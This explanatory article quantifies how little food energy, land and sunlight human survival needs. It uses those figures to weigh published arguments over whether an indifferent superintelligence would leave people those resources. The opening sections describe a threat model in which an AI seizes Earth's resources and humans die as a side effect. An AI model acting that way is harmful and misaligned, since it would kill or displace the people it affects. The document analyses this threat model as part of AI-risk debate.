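# How little of Earth's land, sunlight and matter human survival needs, and whether an indifferent AI would leave it

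## The question and the quantities it compares

To stay alive, people need food, water, breathable air, warmth and somewhere to live, all in amounts that are small compared with what Earth and the Sun supply. A human body uses energy about as fast as a bright incandescent light bulb, and the food energy of all 8.2 billion people now alive equals about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. People who argue about the future of artificial intelligence draw opposite conclusions from these figures about whether a superintelligence would leave people the little they need. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would far outdo the best human minds at nearly every kind of thinking, including science, engineering and planning. It could presumably run its own industry without human workers.

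### Two claims

One answer is that a superintelligence would have no reason to take what people need to survive, because it is so small a share of what the solar system holds that taking it would not be worth the trouble. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber supported the main premise in *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay for Scientific American. He wrote that space is hostile to humans but suits robots, and that it offers far more than Earth's thin film of life, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He expected most AIs to be more interested in space than in living things. Ugo Bardi comes closer to the conclusion in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with the AI model Claude. Bardi grants that people and AIs now compete for land, but he expects this to end as AIs find better energy sources in space, and he writes that they "may leave most of the Earth to us".

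The opposing answer is that an indifferent AI takes whatever yields a gain, however small. Such an AI does not care either way whether people live. Unlike a hostile AI, it would not use resources to kill people for the sake of killing them, but it would also give up nothing to spare them. Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The argument assumes that an AI would want physical resources. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, on the book's website, defends that assumption by arguing that material resources help with most goals.

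Both sides have argued about this before, and the same website, in its *Resources for Chapter 5*, lists "It's a big universe. Why wouldn't AI just leave us alone?" among the questions that the book answers. They agree on the arithmetic. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not give up even Earth's sliver of sunlight, yet he puts the power that keeps all human bodies running at only 800 gigawatts. The two sides disagree about what follows from such a number, which depends partly on what one divides it by.

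### From food to watts

Energy is an amount, and power is the rate at which something uses or supplies it. The unit of power is the watt, which NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget* explains as one joule of energy every second. An incandescent bulb uses 40 to 100 watts and a microwave oven about 1,000. Food labels count energy in kilocalories, each worth 4,184 joules. Someone who eats 2,100 kilocalories a day therefore takes in about 8.8 million joules, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

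2,100 × 4,184 joules ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 102 watts

A person who uses 2,400 kilocalories of food energy a day uses it at an average rate of 116 watts. This rate, called metabolic power, falls during sleep and rises several-fold during hard exercise, but about 100 watts is a fair average.

The figure is hard to measure because people underreport what they eat in surveys, while national food statistics overstate consumption unless they are corrected for waste. *Estimates of energy intake, requirements and imbalances based on anthropometric measurements* (Springmann, 2025) avoids both problems by estimating intake from worldwide data on weight, height and physical activity. It uses equations that the US National Academies derived from direct measurements of the energy people expend. The estimated world average in 2020 was 2,160 kilocalories a day, or 105 watts. If everyone had a healthy weight,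 it would be 2,070 kilocalories, or 100 watts.

Individuals and groups vary around that figure. Springmann's healthy-weight figure runs from 1,900 kilocalories a day for an inactive population to 2,400 for a very active one. Children average 1,200 and young adults about 2,500, so the age of a population matters too. Relief agencies plan with similar numbers. UNHCR's *Emergency food assistance standard* (2025) sets the minimum at 2,100 kilocalories. *Nutrient supply and adequacy of macro- and micronutrients from Swedish agricultural production* (2026) reports that Swedish planners use 2,350 in peacetime and 2,450 in a crisis, when people move about more. These planning figures span roughly 100 to 120 watts, a range that hardly affects a comparison with the Sun.

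The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion in July 2026. At 100 watts each, that many people use 820 billion watts, or about 0.8 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). *Losses, inefficiencies and waste in the global food system* (2017) allowed 2,342 kilocalories a day for each of the 7.0 billion people alive in 2011. That gave 25.1 exajoules a year (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), which is also about 0.8 terawatts because the larger allowance per person offsets the smaller population. The Census Bureau expects the population to peak at 10.6 billion in 2092, which would raise the total to just over one terawatt.

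### What to divide by

Astronomers take their standard values from the International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015). The solar output, meaning all the power that the Sun gives off in every direction, is 3.828 × 10^26 watts. By the time this light reaches Earth's distance it has spread out to 1,361 watts on each square metre that faces the Sun. Earth blocks a disc of it as wide as the planet, so the intercepted sunlight is the area of that disc times the strength of the light:

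π × (6.378 × 10^6 metres)^2 × 1,361 watts per square metre ≈ 1.74 × 10^17 watts

That is 174,000 terawatts. Energy Education's *Earth's energy flow* gives the same figure. A globe has four times the area of a disc of the same width, so NASA's average over the whole planet, day and night, is only about 340 watts per square metre. Clouds, air, ice and bright ground reflect 29 percent of the light to space, and the land and oceans absorb 48 percent.

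Other flows of energy on Earth are far smaller. Wikipedia's *Earth's energy budget* puts the heat escaping from the planet's interior at 47 terawatts and human energy production in 2019 at 160,000 terawatt-hours, which is an average of about 18 terawatts. The table compares each of these with the metabolic power of everyone alive, which is 0.82 terawatts before rounding.

| Compared with | Power in terawatts | Share that 0.82 terawatts would be |
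|---|---|---|
| Human energy production (2019) | 18 | 4.5 percent |
| Heat from Earth's interior | 47 | 1.7 percent |
| Sunlight that land and oceans absorb | 84,000 | 10 parts in a million |
| Intercepted sunlight | 174,000 | 5 parts in a million |
| Solar output | 3.8 × 10^14 | 2 parts in 10^15 |

The share is about two billion times smaller in the last row than in the row above it, although people eat the same amount in both. The right row depends on what the AI could otherwise get. An AI whose machines are all on Earth can't use light that misses the planet, so the fair comparison is with the sunlight that reaches Earth, or even with the much smaller supply from existing power stations. The bottom row is relevant only if the AI can build something like a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical cloud of collectors around the Sun that captures most or all of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed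 the idea in 1960. Some writers use "Dyson sphere" or "Dyson shell" to mean much the same thing.

The fraction's numerator needs as much care as its denominator. The 0.8 terawatts is the energy in the food that people eat. It doesn't include the sunlight that crops fail to turn into food, or the sunlight that warms the air and keeps the oceans from freezing. Schmidhuber's figure of less than a billionth of the Sun's light and Yudkowsky's of about 4.5 parts in ten billion both refer to all the light that reaches Earth, which is more than 200,000 times the food figure. Either quantity could be called "a tiny fraction of the Sun", and an argument that switches between them is wrong by that factor.

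*Area per Person on a Global Basis* (Hetherington, 2008) gives Earth's surface area as 510 million square kilometres, of which 29.2 percent is land. That makes 149 million square kilometres of land, or about 1.8 hectares for each person now alive, much of it desert, ice or mountain. Any farm or city takes up 3.4 times as large a share of the land as of the whole surface, so the percentage depends on which total is used.

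Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10^24 kilograms. If every person weighed 65 kilograms, the average used in *Losses, inefficiencies and waste in the global food system* to calculate protein needs, all human bodies together would weigh about 530 million tonnes, or roughly 9 parts in 10^14 of Earth's mass. The true figure is lower because children weigh less. The other seven planets together have about 446 times Earth's mass, with Jupiter accounting for 318 of that, and the Sun has 333,000 times Earth's mass. *On eating the sun* (2025) points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and treats that mass as possible raw material for computers.

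Earth looks less negligible when compared by mass than by sunlight. It receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but it makes up about 0.2 percent of the mass of all the planets. Most of the rest is in Jupiter and Saturn, which are largely hydrogen and helium, and in Uranus and Neptune, which are largely water and other ices. Among the four rocky planets (Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars), Earth has about half the mass. An AI that wanted rock and metal to build with would therefore gain much more from Earth than one that wanted only light.

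### What counts as survival

"Human survival" can mean that everyone now alive goes on living, that some millions do, or only that enough people remain for the species to last. The resources needed depend on which is meant. Everyone now alive needs 0.8 terawatts of food energy. Ten million people need one gigawatt, which is about the output of a large power station and 6 parts in a billion of the sunlight Earth intercepts.

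Nobody has settled on the smallest population that can last. It would have to be large enough to avoid inbreeding, recover from disasters and preserve the skills its way of life depends on, so the minimum varies with its technology. Each thousand people would add a tenth of a megawatt to the power needed.

The moral difference is at least as large as the physical one. If an AI kept ten million people and let the rest die, the human species would survive, but more than 99.8 percent of people would be dead. Someone who says that human survival would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources may mean the survival of the species or of everyone alive, and the versions that need fewer resources do so partly because they leave out nearly everybody.

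Bare survival takes less than a decent life. The limited evidence in the UK government's *Minimum calorie and nutritional requirements rapid evidence summary*, which concerns disasters such as a national power cut, suggests that people can get through a brief period on few or no calories with only minor symptoms. Over years they need much more. Our World in Data's *Minimum dietary energy requirement* reproduces the definition used by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which sets the minimum at the energy that keeps people at the lowest acceptable body weight while they do little physical activity. *From Food Insufficiency towards Trade Dependency* gives the FAO's world averages for 1990 to 2005 as 1,820 kilocalories a day (88 watts) for this minimum and 2,200 (107 watts) for the ordinary requirement.

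So a bare existence would reduce the food people need by less than a fifth. The larger differences are in what people use besides food. FEWS NET's *Livelihoods Explorer*, a tool from a famine early-warning network, converts households' food and income into kilocalories. Even its survival threshold is above 2,100 a day, because people must also pay for essentials other than food. Worldwide, people produced 18 terawatts in 2019 for heating, transport, industry and everything else, about 22 times the metabolic power of everyone now alive. Much of that power goes to things people could live without, though a fair part goes into growing, moving and cooking food.

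## How much land it takes to feed people

Crops turn very little of the sunlight that falls on them into food, so a person who uses 100 watts of food energy needs a fair-sized plot to supply it. The plot's size depends on how much food energy the person uses in a year and on the edible yield, which is the food energy a piece of land produces in a year once the parts people can't eat are removed. It also depends on how much of the harvest anyone eats:

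land per person = yearly food energy ÷ (edible yield × share of the harvest eaten)

The share eaten is always below one, because farmers keep back some grain as seed and lose more to pests, spills and rot.

### Living on one crop

Wheat makes a good first example because it covers more land than any other staple. Leger, Matassa and colleagues (2021), in *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently*, collected FAO statistics for nine staple crops from 2017 to 2019. The world harvested 757 million tonnes of wheat a year from 216 million hectares, or 3.5 tonnes per hectare. A kilogram of wheat holds about 3,340 kilocalories, so an average hectare yields 11.7 million. Someone who eats 2,100 kilocalories a day needs 766,500 a year. If people eat nine-tenths of the grain, the sum is:

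766,500 ÷ (11.7 million × 0.9) ≈ 0.073 hectares

Feeding one person takes 730 square metres of land, a little less than three tennis courts. Feeding 8.2 billion people takes about 600 million hectares, or 4 percent of all land. This assumes that a tenth of the grain is wasted. If a third were wasted, the share would rise to 5.4 percent.

Leger and colleagues estimate that maize yields 2,640 edible kilocalories per square metre a year, compared with 1,390 for wheat. (Their wheat figure is about a fifth higher than the one above because they weight each country's yield by how much it produces, which favours productive countries.) At the same rate of loss, a person could live on 320 square metres of maize. American farms average about 11 tonnes of maize per hectare. At that yield, 220 square metres would be enough, and everyone alive could get enough calories from 1.2 percent of the land.

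The best wheat fields come close to that. Data researcher Hannah Ritchie's article *Vertical farming*, in Sustainability by Numbers, gives the outdoor record as 17 tonnes per hectare, on a farm in New Zealand. That yield is nearly five times the world average and would feed a person from 150 square metres.

All these yields depend on modern farming. *On the potential for crop yield increases to spare land* (Villoria 2026) reports that world crop production grew by 250 percent between 1961 and 2015, and that higher yields account for 89 percent of the growth. In the 1960s most of the gain in yields came from using more inputs, such as fertiliser. The new high-yielding varieties needed more fertiliser and labour than the old ones. Later growth came mainly from better technology, but these improvements have slowed. The combined productivity of all farm inputs rose by 2 percent a year from 2001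 to 2010 but by only 0.45 percent a year from 2021 to 2023, when two-thirds of the growth in output came from using more inputs per hectare.

People left with their fields but without factories, fuel or spare parts would therefore need much more land than calculated above. If wheat yields fell to one tonne per hectare, each person would need 0.26 hectares. That is more than the world's total cropland per person in 2022, which included land for feed, fibre and fuel crops.

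Harvests vary with the weather, so a plot sized for the average yield is enough only if people can store grain from good years for bad ones. Without reserves, they need enough land for their worst harvest. If that harvest were 30 percent below average, the wheat plot would need to be about 1,040 square metres instead of 730.

### A full diet

Nobody could stay healthy on wheat alone, because its protein has too little lysine, an amino acid the body can't make. By Leger and colleagues' figures, 2,100 kilocalories of wheat contain about 77 grams of protein. Cereals score 42 out of 100 and beef 92 on a standard measure of protein quality, which accounts for digestibility and missing amino acids, according to Our World in Data's *If the world adopted a plant-based diet* (2021). By that measure, the 77 grams are worth about 32, well short of the 54 grams that the World Health Organization's guideline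 implies for a 65-kilogram adult. Cassava would be far worse, since the same amount of energy from it brings only about 17 grams of protein before any adjustment for quality.

Better protein need not take much more land. Soybeans score about as well as beef for protein quality. If a person gets 40 grams of protein a day from soybeans, which takes about 127 square metres, and the rest of their energy from wheat, the total plot grows by 6 percent, from 551 to 586 square metres. This uses Leger and colleagues' yields and assumes no losses. Fat doesn't need much land either, at least in the tropics, where oil palm produces about as many kilocalories per square metre as maize.

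Vegetables and fruit add to the land needed, because they supply vitamins and minerals but little energy. Farms also need more land because they leave fields fallow or rotate crops to keep the soil fertile, and because households throw food away. Vitamin B12 has to come from animal products or supplements, and making supplements requires an industry but hardly any land.

Our World in Data's *How much of the world's land would we need* describes a calculation by Peter Alexander and colleagues of how much farmland the world would need if everyone ate a given country's average diet. It used diets from 2011 and world average yields. The results differ by a factor of 14 between countries. The average diet in Liberia or Mozambique would take 13 percent of habitable land (land that is neither desert, ice nor bare rock), or about 9 percent of all land. Even that is more than twice the wheat figure,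 and these diets leave many people short of vitamins and minerals. The American diet would take 138 percent of habitable land, so the whole world could not eat that way at those yields.

### What farming uses now

Farms occupy about half of habitable land, or more than a third of all land. In the data that Our World in Data uses, pasture makes up almost three-quarters of farmland. Including the cropland that grows animal feed, livestock use around 80 percent of farmland. Meat and dairy supply less than 20 percent of the world's calories.

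Animals burn most of what they eat to stay alive, just as people do. Cattle produce about 2 kilocalories of beef for every 100 kilocalories of feed, although pigs and poultry are more efficient. People eat only 48 percent of the world's cereals directly. Animals eat 41 percent, and the other 11 percent goes to industrial uses, mainly biofuels.

Cropland is the better measure of how much good soil a person uses. In 1900 there were 0.76 hectares per person. Villoria gives 0.347 hectares for 1985 and 0.217 for 2022, a fall of 37.5 percent. The 2022 figure is still three times the wheat plot. Animal feed, biofuels, fibres such as cotton, waste, and foods that give less energy per hectare all contribute to the gap.

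### Changing the diet

Our World in Data describes the best-known estimate of how much land people could save by giving up animal products. Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek gathered data from about 38,000 farms in 119 countries on how much land each food needs. The average world diet of 2010 used 4.1 billion hectares. If everyone ate only plants, the total would fall to about 1 billion hectares, because the world would need no pasture or feed crops, and the cropland for human food would grow by less than the feed crops had taken up.

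With about 7 billion people at the time, this comes to 0.14 hectares each. The same diet for today's 8.2 billion would take roughly 1.2 billion hectares, or 8 percent of all land. That is twice the share for wheat alone, and a much better guide to what a healthy population needs.

The 3 billion hectares saved are less certain than the 1 billion that remain. Researchers disagree about how sparsely grazed land can be and still count as pasture, and Poore and Nemecek count 43 percent of habitable land as farmland where the FAO counts 50 percent. Their estimate also leaves out biofuels and other industrial crops. The 1 billion figure depends more on what people would grow. They couldn't just eat the cereals now fed to animals, and would have to plant more beans, peas and other legumes for protein. Because the data come from working farms, the estimate also assumes the fertiliser, machinery and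 irrigation that those farms use.

Peters, Picardy and colleagues (2016), in *Carrying capacity of U.S. agricultural land*, estimated how many people a fixed area of American farmland could feed on each of ten diets, from what Americans ate at the time to a fully vegan one. They assumed no foreign trade and held yields and waste constant. The American diet needed 1.08 hectares per person, and the vegetarian and vegan diets needed 0.13 to 0.14.

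A vegan diet nevertheless didn't feed the most people. The same land could feed 807 million people on a vegetarian diet with milk, 769 million on a diet with a little meat, 735 million on the vegan diet and 402 million on the American diet. TABLE, a research platform on food systems, explains in its summary that a vegan population uses all the land fit for crops such as wheat and vegetables but leaves the rest unused. The model had 95 million hectares of that cropland, plus 39 million for perennial fodder crops and 299 million for grazing. Cattle can turn grass from the other land into milk and meat, so each person needs slightly less of the scarce cropland. Dividing the 95 million hectares by the number of people fed gives 0.129 hectares per person for the vegan diet and 0.118 for the vegetarian one.

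Livestock therefore help only on grassland that can't grow crops, which makes up about two-thirds of the world's pasture. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Peters and colleagues' results depended heavily on how much cropland they assumed was available for cultivated crops. A plant-based diet would be the better choice for keeping people alive on the smallest possible area, but if they had to live on a particular tract with a lot of rough grazing, keeping some animals would feed more of them.

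### Growing crops under lamps

Farming needs land mainly because sunlight is spread out. With enough power from another source, people can grow food in much less space. Greenhouses already reduce the land needed. *Opportunities to produce food from substantially less land* (Godfray, Poore and Ritchie, 2024) reports that greenhouse tomatoes can yield over 500 tonnes per hectare, at least 15 times as much as tomatoes grown outdoors. Vertical farms use even less land by stacking plants in layers under electric lamps.

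Asseng, Guarin and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Wheat yield potential in controlled-environment vertical farms* that ten layers of wheat grown indoors on one hectare would produce 700 tonnes of grain a year, and up to 1,940 tonnes if growers optimized the light, temperature, carbon dioxide and the plants themselves. That is 220 to 600 times the yield of an average field. At 700 tonnes, with a tenth of the grain lost, a person would need 3.6 square metres of ground. A building complex about the size of Belgium could grow enough wheat for everyone alive.

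Nobody has built the ten-layer farm. Asseng and colleagues measured a single crop in one layer, which yielded about 14 tonnes per hectare. They multiplied that by five harvests a year and ten layers to get the 700 tonnes, which they call measured. The higher figure implies about 39 tonnes per hectare from each layer at each harvest.

More recent trials support the lower estimate better than the 1,940-tonne one. In *Positive impact of hydroponics and artificial light on yield and quality*, Bassu, Eichelsbacher and colleagues (2025) grew a dwarf wheat that NASA had helped develop for controlled environments, using a nutrient solution instead of soil. They ran three experiments, each with more light than the last, and in the brightest they also raised carbon dioxide to more than twice its outdoor level. The plots, which covered less than three square metres per layer, yielded 7.6, 12.2 and 15.8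 tonnes per hectare, each within about 75 days. Repeated all year, the best harvest would give 76 tonnes per hectare for each layer, slightly more than Asseng and colleagues assumed. Bassu and colleagues thought that heavier grains might raise a single harvest to 21.9 tonnes of dry grain per hectare, which is still far below what the 1,940-tonne estimate requires.

Other trials did worse. In *The Impact of a Six-Hour Light–Dark Cycle on Wheat Ear Emergence*, Clauw, Van de Put and colleagues (2024) used an ordinary commercial variety, planted much less densely, and could not start harvesting until 111 to 131 days after sowing, which allows about three harvests a year. In one chamber, where 12 hours of light alternated with 12 of darkness, the first ears took 199 days to appear and there was no harvest.

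More light doesn't always help either. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Light Spectrum, Intensity, and Photoperiod Are Key for Production* that yields rose with brightness up to about a third of full sunlight and then fell. Keeping the lamps on 24 hours a day instead of 22 cut the yield by 13 percent, even though the plants received the same total light.

Plants can also run out of places to store what they make. *Think sink, not source* (Meeuws, Heeling and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of lettuce and tomatoes that includes this limit. The highest yield it predicts for future lettuce varieties is less than half of what an earlier model predicted. The paper does not cover wheat, but its finding is a reason for caution about any forecast based only on how much light a plant receives.

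Potatoes may be a better crop than wheat to grow under lamps. According to *New publication*, a notice from the Technical University of Munich, a review of 171 publications found that potatoes yielded the most, at 33 grams of edible dry matter per square metre a day. That is about 120 kilocalories, so roughly 17 square metres could supply one person's energy.

### Where the lamps get their power

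The ground under a vertical farm is only part of the land it uses, because something has to power the lamps. Bassu and colleagues recorded how much light their plants received, which makes it possible to work out roughly how much electricity a person's wheat would take. In the brightest trial each square metre received 4,086 moles of light (a mole is about 6 × 10^23 particles, here photons). Good LED lamps produce about 3 millionths of a mole of usable light per joule, so the lamps would need about 380 kilowatt-hours for a harvest of 1.58 kilograms. That is 240 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of wheat. A person who lived on wheat would eat about 230 kilograms a year:

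230 kilograms × 240 kilowatt-hours ≈ 55,000 kilowatt-hours a year ≈ 6.3 kilowatts

The lamps would use more than 60 watts for every watt of food, not counting pumps, cooling or waste. To feed 8.2 billion people, they would need about 51 terawatts, nearly three times the world's energy production in 2019.

At 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the light for a kilogram of wheat grown this way would cost about 24 dollars, roughly a hundred times what the grain sells for. Ritchie cites a separate study that reached the same ratio. She expects cereals to remain an outdoor crop for a long time and writes that vertical farming means "swapping a land problem for an energy one". *From yield to nutrition*, a review published in October 2026, still lists energy, capital costs and scale as the obstacles to growing staples indoors.

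If the lamps run on solar power, solar farms take up much of the land saved by growing food indoors. Leger and colleagues looked at 628 large solar farms and found that a typical one turned 4.9 percent of the sunlight falling on its site into electricity. A panel achieves 20 percent or so in tests, and the gaps between rows are part of the reason for the difference. In a sunny place that receives 2,000 kilowatt-hours per square metre a year, such a farm delivers about 98 kilowatt-hours per square metre. The lamps needed to feed one person would require 560 square metres of solar farm, or 620 if a tenth of the grain is lost, compared with 730 for an ordinary wheat field. Packing the panels edge to edge might halve the area of the solar farm.

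The indoor plants made about five times as much grain from the same amount of light as the same variety did in a field in Sardinia, and panels also collect sunlight in months when a wheat field has no crop. But the panels and lamps lose most of the energy before it reaches the plants. This cancels nearly all of that gain, so indoor and field wheat need similar amounts of land.

A less efficient indoor farm would need more land than it saved. Low-tech Magazine (2021) calculated that one small indoor wheat farm needed 20 square metres of solar panels for every square metre of wheat. Feeding one person would take 91 square metres of wheat, and therefore about 1,800 square metres of panels, well over twice the area of the field the farm would replace. Each loaf of bread would cost at least 345 euros.

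Indoor farms protect crops from drought, frost and pests and reuse most of their water, but they need constant power, working lamps and pumps, and a steady supply of dissolved nutrients. Solar panels outside would still produce less power if the sky darkened. Nuclear power would avoid that problem and take up little land, so the farm's total land use would be closer to the small footprint of its building. But the farm would still need 6.3 kilowatts per person, which its owner could use for something else.

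### Food without crops

People can also use bacteria instead of plants to turn power into food. Leger and colleagues modelled a system in which electricity from solar panels splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and bacteria grow on the hydrogen and on carbon dioxide captured from the air. A final step extracts the protein, because people can't safely eat large amounts of the whole bacteria. The bacteria are rich in nucleic acids (the material of genes), which raise uric acid in the blood and can cause gout.

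Each step loses energy. The solar farm captures 4.9 percent of the sunlight, water splitting keeps 70 percent of the electricity it receives, the bacteria keep 32 percent of the energy in the hydrogen, and the protein holds 55 percent of the energy in the bacteria. Only about two-thirds of the electricity goes into splitting water, since the rest runs the air capture, the tanks and the processing. Together:

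0.049 × 0.70 × 0.32 × 0.55 × 0.665 ≈ 0.004

So about 0.4 percent of the sunlight ends up in food, compared with less than 0.1 percent in an average wheat field. One hectare in a sunny place would produce 15 tonnes of protein a year, against 1.1 tonnes from soybeans. According to TABLE's summary of the model, that is enough protein for 520 people at 80 grams a day each, compared with 40 for soybeans. Bacteria fed on sugar from sugar beet would supply enough for 90. Unlike the yields quoted for vertical farms, these figures include the land under the solar panels.

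These figures cover only protein. Eighty grams of protein supply about 320 kilocalories, or 15 percent of the energy a person eats. The 15 tonnes would meet the energy needs of only about 80 people, and nobody can live on protein alone. If the bacteria supplied a person's protein and maize supplied the rest of their energy, the two would take 265 square metres before losses, not much less than the 290 for maize alone. The saving is much larger for people who now get their protein from beef.

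The model uses laboratory results for bacterial growth because there were no data from industrial plants. It includes the energy needed to supply the bacteria with nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur, but not the energy needed to build the facilities or make the chemicals that capture carbon dioxide. Such a plant could operate in a desert without rain, but it would need a chemical industry.

Chemists can make some foods without using living things. Germany made margarine from coal products during the Second World War, as Godfray and colleagues recount. Fats are the easiest foods to make this way because many other food molecules, including sugars and most amino acids, come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Living things mostly use only one form, but ordinary chemical synthesis produces a mixture that is expensive to separate. Replacing oil crops with synthetic fats could free at most about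 7 percent of farmland, the share those crops occupy.

### Land and sunlight per person

The table compares these figures. Those for the American diet, the vegan diet and protein use the losses or portions given in the original studies, and the figure for the world plant-based diet is based on data from real farms. All the other figures assume that a tenth of the harvest is wasted.

| How people get their food | Land per person (square metres) | Share of all land for 8.2 billion people | What it depends on |
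|---|---|---|---|
| American diet | 10,800 | 59 percent | Fertiliser, machinery, some irrigation, stable weather |
| Plant-based diet, world average | 1,400 | 8 percent | The same, and vitamin B12 supplements |
| Vegan diet on US cropland | 1,300 | 7 percent | The same, and vitamin B12 supplements |
| Wheat only, 3.5 tonnes per hectare | 730 | 4 percent | Fertiliser, machinery, stable weather; not a healthy diet |
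| Maize only, 11 tonnes per hectare | 220 | 1.2 percent | Heavy use of fertiliser, good soil and weather; not a healthy diet |
| Wheat under lamps, building only | 3.6 | 0.02 percent | Constant power from elsewhere |
| Wheat under lamps, with solar farm | 620 | 3.4 percent | Panels, lamps, pumps, nutrients, clear skies |
| Protein from bacteria, with solar farm | 19 | 0.1 percent | Panels, a chemical industry, clear skies; 15 percent of food energy |

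Land area is a reasonable measure of what farming takes from other people and from wildlife, but the sunlight falling on the land may matter more to an AI that wants energy. A square metre of farmland receives roughly 1,600 kilowatt-hours of sunlight a year, so one person's wheat field takes in about 130 kilowatts to deliver 100 watts of food. Fields like that for everyone alive would receive about 1,100 terawatts, or 0.6 percent of the sunlight Earth intercepts. That is more than a thousand times the energy in the food itself, which is five millionths of intercepted sunlight.

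Better technology can close much of that gap. Leger and colleagues' bacteria need about 12 watts of electricity for each watt of food, a fifth of what the lamps need, and any method would need at least the one watt that the food contains. But somebody would have to build and run the equipment. An AI with good enough methods could feed people from its own factories using a few terawatts. If it left people to farm for themselves instead, it would have to leave them their fields and the sunlight those fields receive.

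## Why an open planet needs nearly all its sunlight

The food people eat holds about five millionths of the energy in the sunlight that reaches Earth. But an open Earth, where people live under the natural atmosphere and climate, could not safely lose a tenth of that sunlight, because people depend on it for more than food. Most of it warms the ground, sea and air before leaving as infrared radiation. This warmth keeps the oceans liquid, evaporates the water that falls as rain and drives the winds that carry rain inland. Evaporation alone takes up about a quarter of the sunlight that reaches Earth, more than 50,000 times the energy in everyone's food.

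### From sunlight to grain

The average of 340 watts above each square metre of Earth adds up to some 2,980 kilowatt-hours a year, of which farmland receives roughly 1,600. Zhu, Long and Ort (2010), in *Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield*, calculate a harvest by multiplying the remaining steps:

harvested energy = sunlight in the growing season × usable share × share that leaves intercept × share the plant stores × share in the harvested part

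They apply this to a field of modern soybeans in Illinois. Over the growing season, the field received 620 megajoules of usable light per square metre. Plants can use only visible light, which carries 48.7 percent of the Sun's energy, so total sunlight for the season was about 1,270 megajoules, or 350 kilowatt-hours, per square metre. That is 22 percent of what a typical square metre of farmland receives in a year. The rest arrives when no crop is growing.

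| Step | Share that passes this step | Share of the original sunlight left |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the field | 54 percent | 54 percent |
| Arrives while the crop is growing | 22 percent | 12 percent |
| Has a wavelength plants can use | 48.7 percent | 5.8 percent |
| Lands on leaves that absorb it | 89 percent | 5.1 percent |
| Becomes plant material | 3.2 percent | 0.16 percent |
| Ends up in the seed | 60 percent | 0.10 percent |

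An average wheat field does about half as well as the Illinois soybeans. It yields 11.7 million kilocalories per hectare, or 1.36 kilowatt-hours per square metre, which is 0.046 percent of the sunlight above the field. The soybeans had good soil and yielded 4.6 tonnes per hectare, against 3.5 for the world's wheat. Soybeans are also oily, so they hold more energy per kilogram than wheat. The soybean figure also counts all the energy released by burning the seeds, including some that people can't digest.

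By far the largest loss occurs when the plant turns light into plant material, and much of it is unavoidable. Zhu and colleagues calculate the losses in an ideal leaf. Of all the solar energy that strikes it, 48.7 percent has a usable wavelength and the leaf absorbs 43.8 percent. The leaf's chemistry can't use all the energy in blue light, which leaves 37.2 percent. Thermodynamic limits and the energy needed to build sugar from carbon dioxide reduce this to 12.6 percent. In wheat, rice and soybeans, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide sometimes takes up oxygen instead, and reversing this uses about half of what remains. After the plant has used some of the rest to sustain itself, 4.6 percent is left. Maize and sugar cane avoid the oxygen problem by concentrating carbon dioxide around the enzyme, so their limit is 6 percent.

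The Illinois soybeans stored about 1.5 percent of the full sunlight they intercepted, a third of their limit. Leaves at the top of a crop receive more light than they can process. A leaf uses more than 80 percent of the usable light it absorbs in dim light, but less than 10 percent in full sun. Zhu and colleagues thought that plant breeders and genetic engineers could eventually more than double yields.

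Better crops would need less land, but they would still need warmth. Wheat fields large enough to feed everyone alive would receive 0.6 percent of the sunlight Earth intercepts. If an AI left only that sunlight, cold air from the dark rest of the planet would mix with the air over the fields, and the crops would freeze.

### How sunlight sets the temperature

A planet warms until it gives off as much heat as it absorbs. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write this balance for each square metre of the surface, with no heat from industry, as:

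(S ÷ 4) × (1 − A) = τ × σ × T⁴

S is the strength of sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun, so S ÷ 4 is the global average of 340 watts per square meter. A is the share that Earth reflects, about 0.29, which brings the left side to 242 watts. On the right, T is the surface temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius above absolute zero) and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10^-8. At Earth's average of about 288 kelvins, or 15 °C, the surface radiates 390 watts. The factor τ allows for the greenhouse effect, which returns some of that heat to the ground. For the two sides to match, τ must be about 0.62.

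If A and τ stay fixed, the temperature follows the fourth root of absorbed sunlight:

new temperature = 288 kelvins × (share of sunlight left)^(1/4)

The planet's temperature varies with the fourth root of the sunlight it absorbs. Losing 1 percent of that sunlight, or 2.4 watts per square metre, lowers the temperature by only a quarter of a percent, but on a scale that starts at absolute zero, that is 0.7 °C. A 10 percent loss would cool the planet by 7.5 °C.

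The real cooling would be larger, because A and τ do not stay fixed. Colder air holds less water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and spreading snow and ice reflect more light. Climate scientists measure the combined strength of such feedbacks by the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubled from its preindustrial level. Doubling it has the same initial effect as adding about 3.9 watts per square metre. Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026), in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, put the sensitivity at 2.8 °C, with a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 4.0. They based this on reconstructions of a warm period about three million years ago and of the last ice age, after correcting for the way ice sheets had amplified both changes. A 1 percent loss of sunlight would then cool the planet by:

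2.4 ÷ 3.9 × 2.8 °C ≈ 1.7 °C

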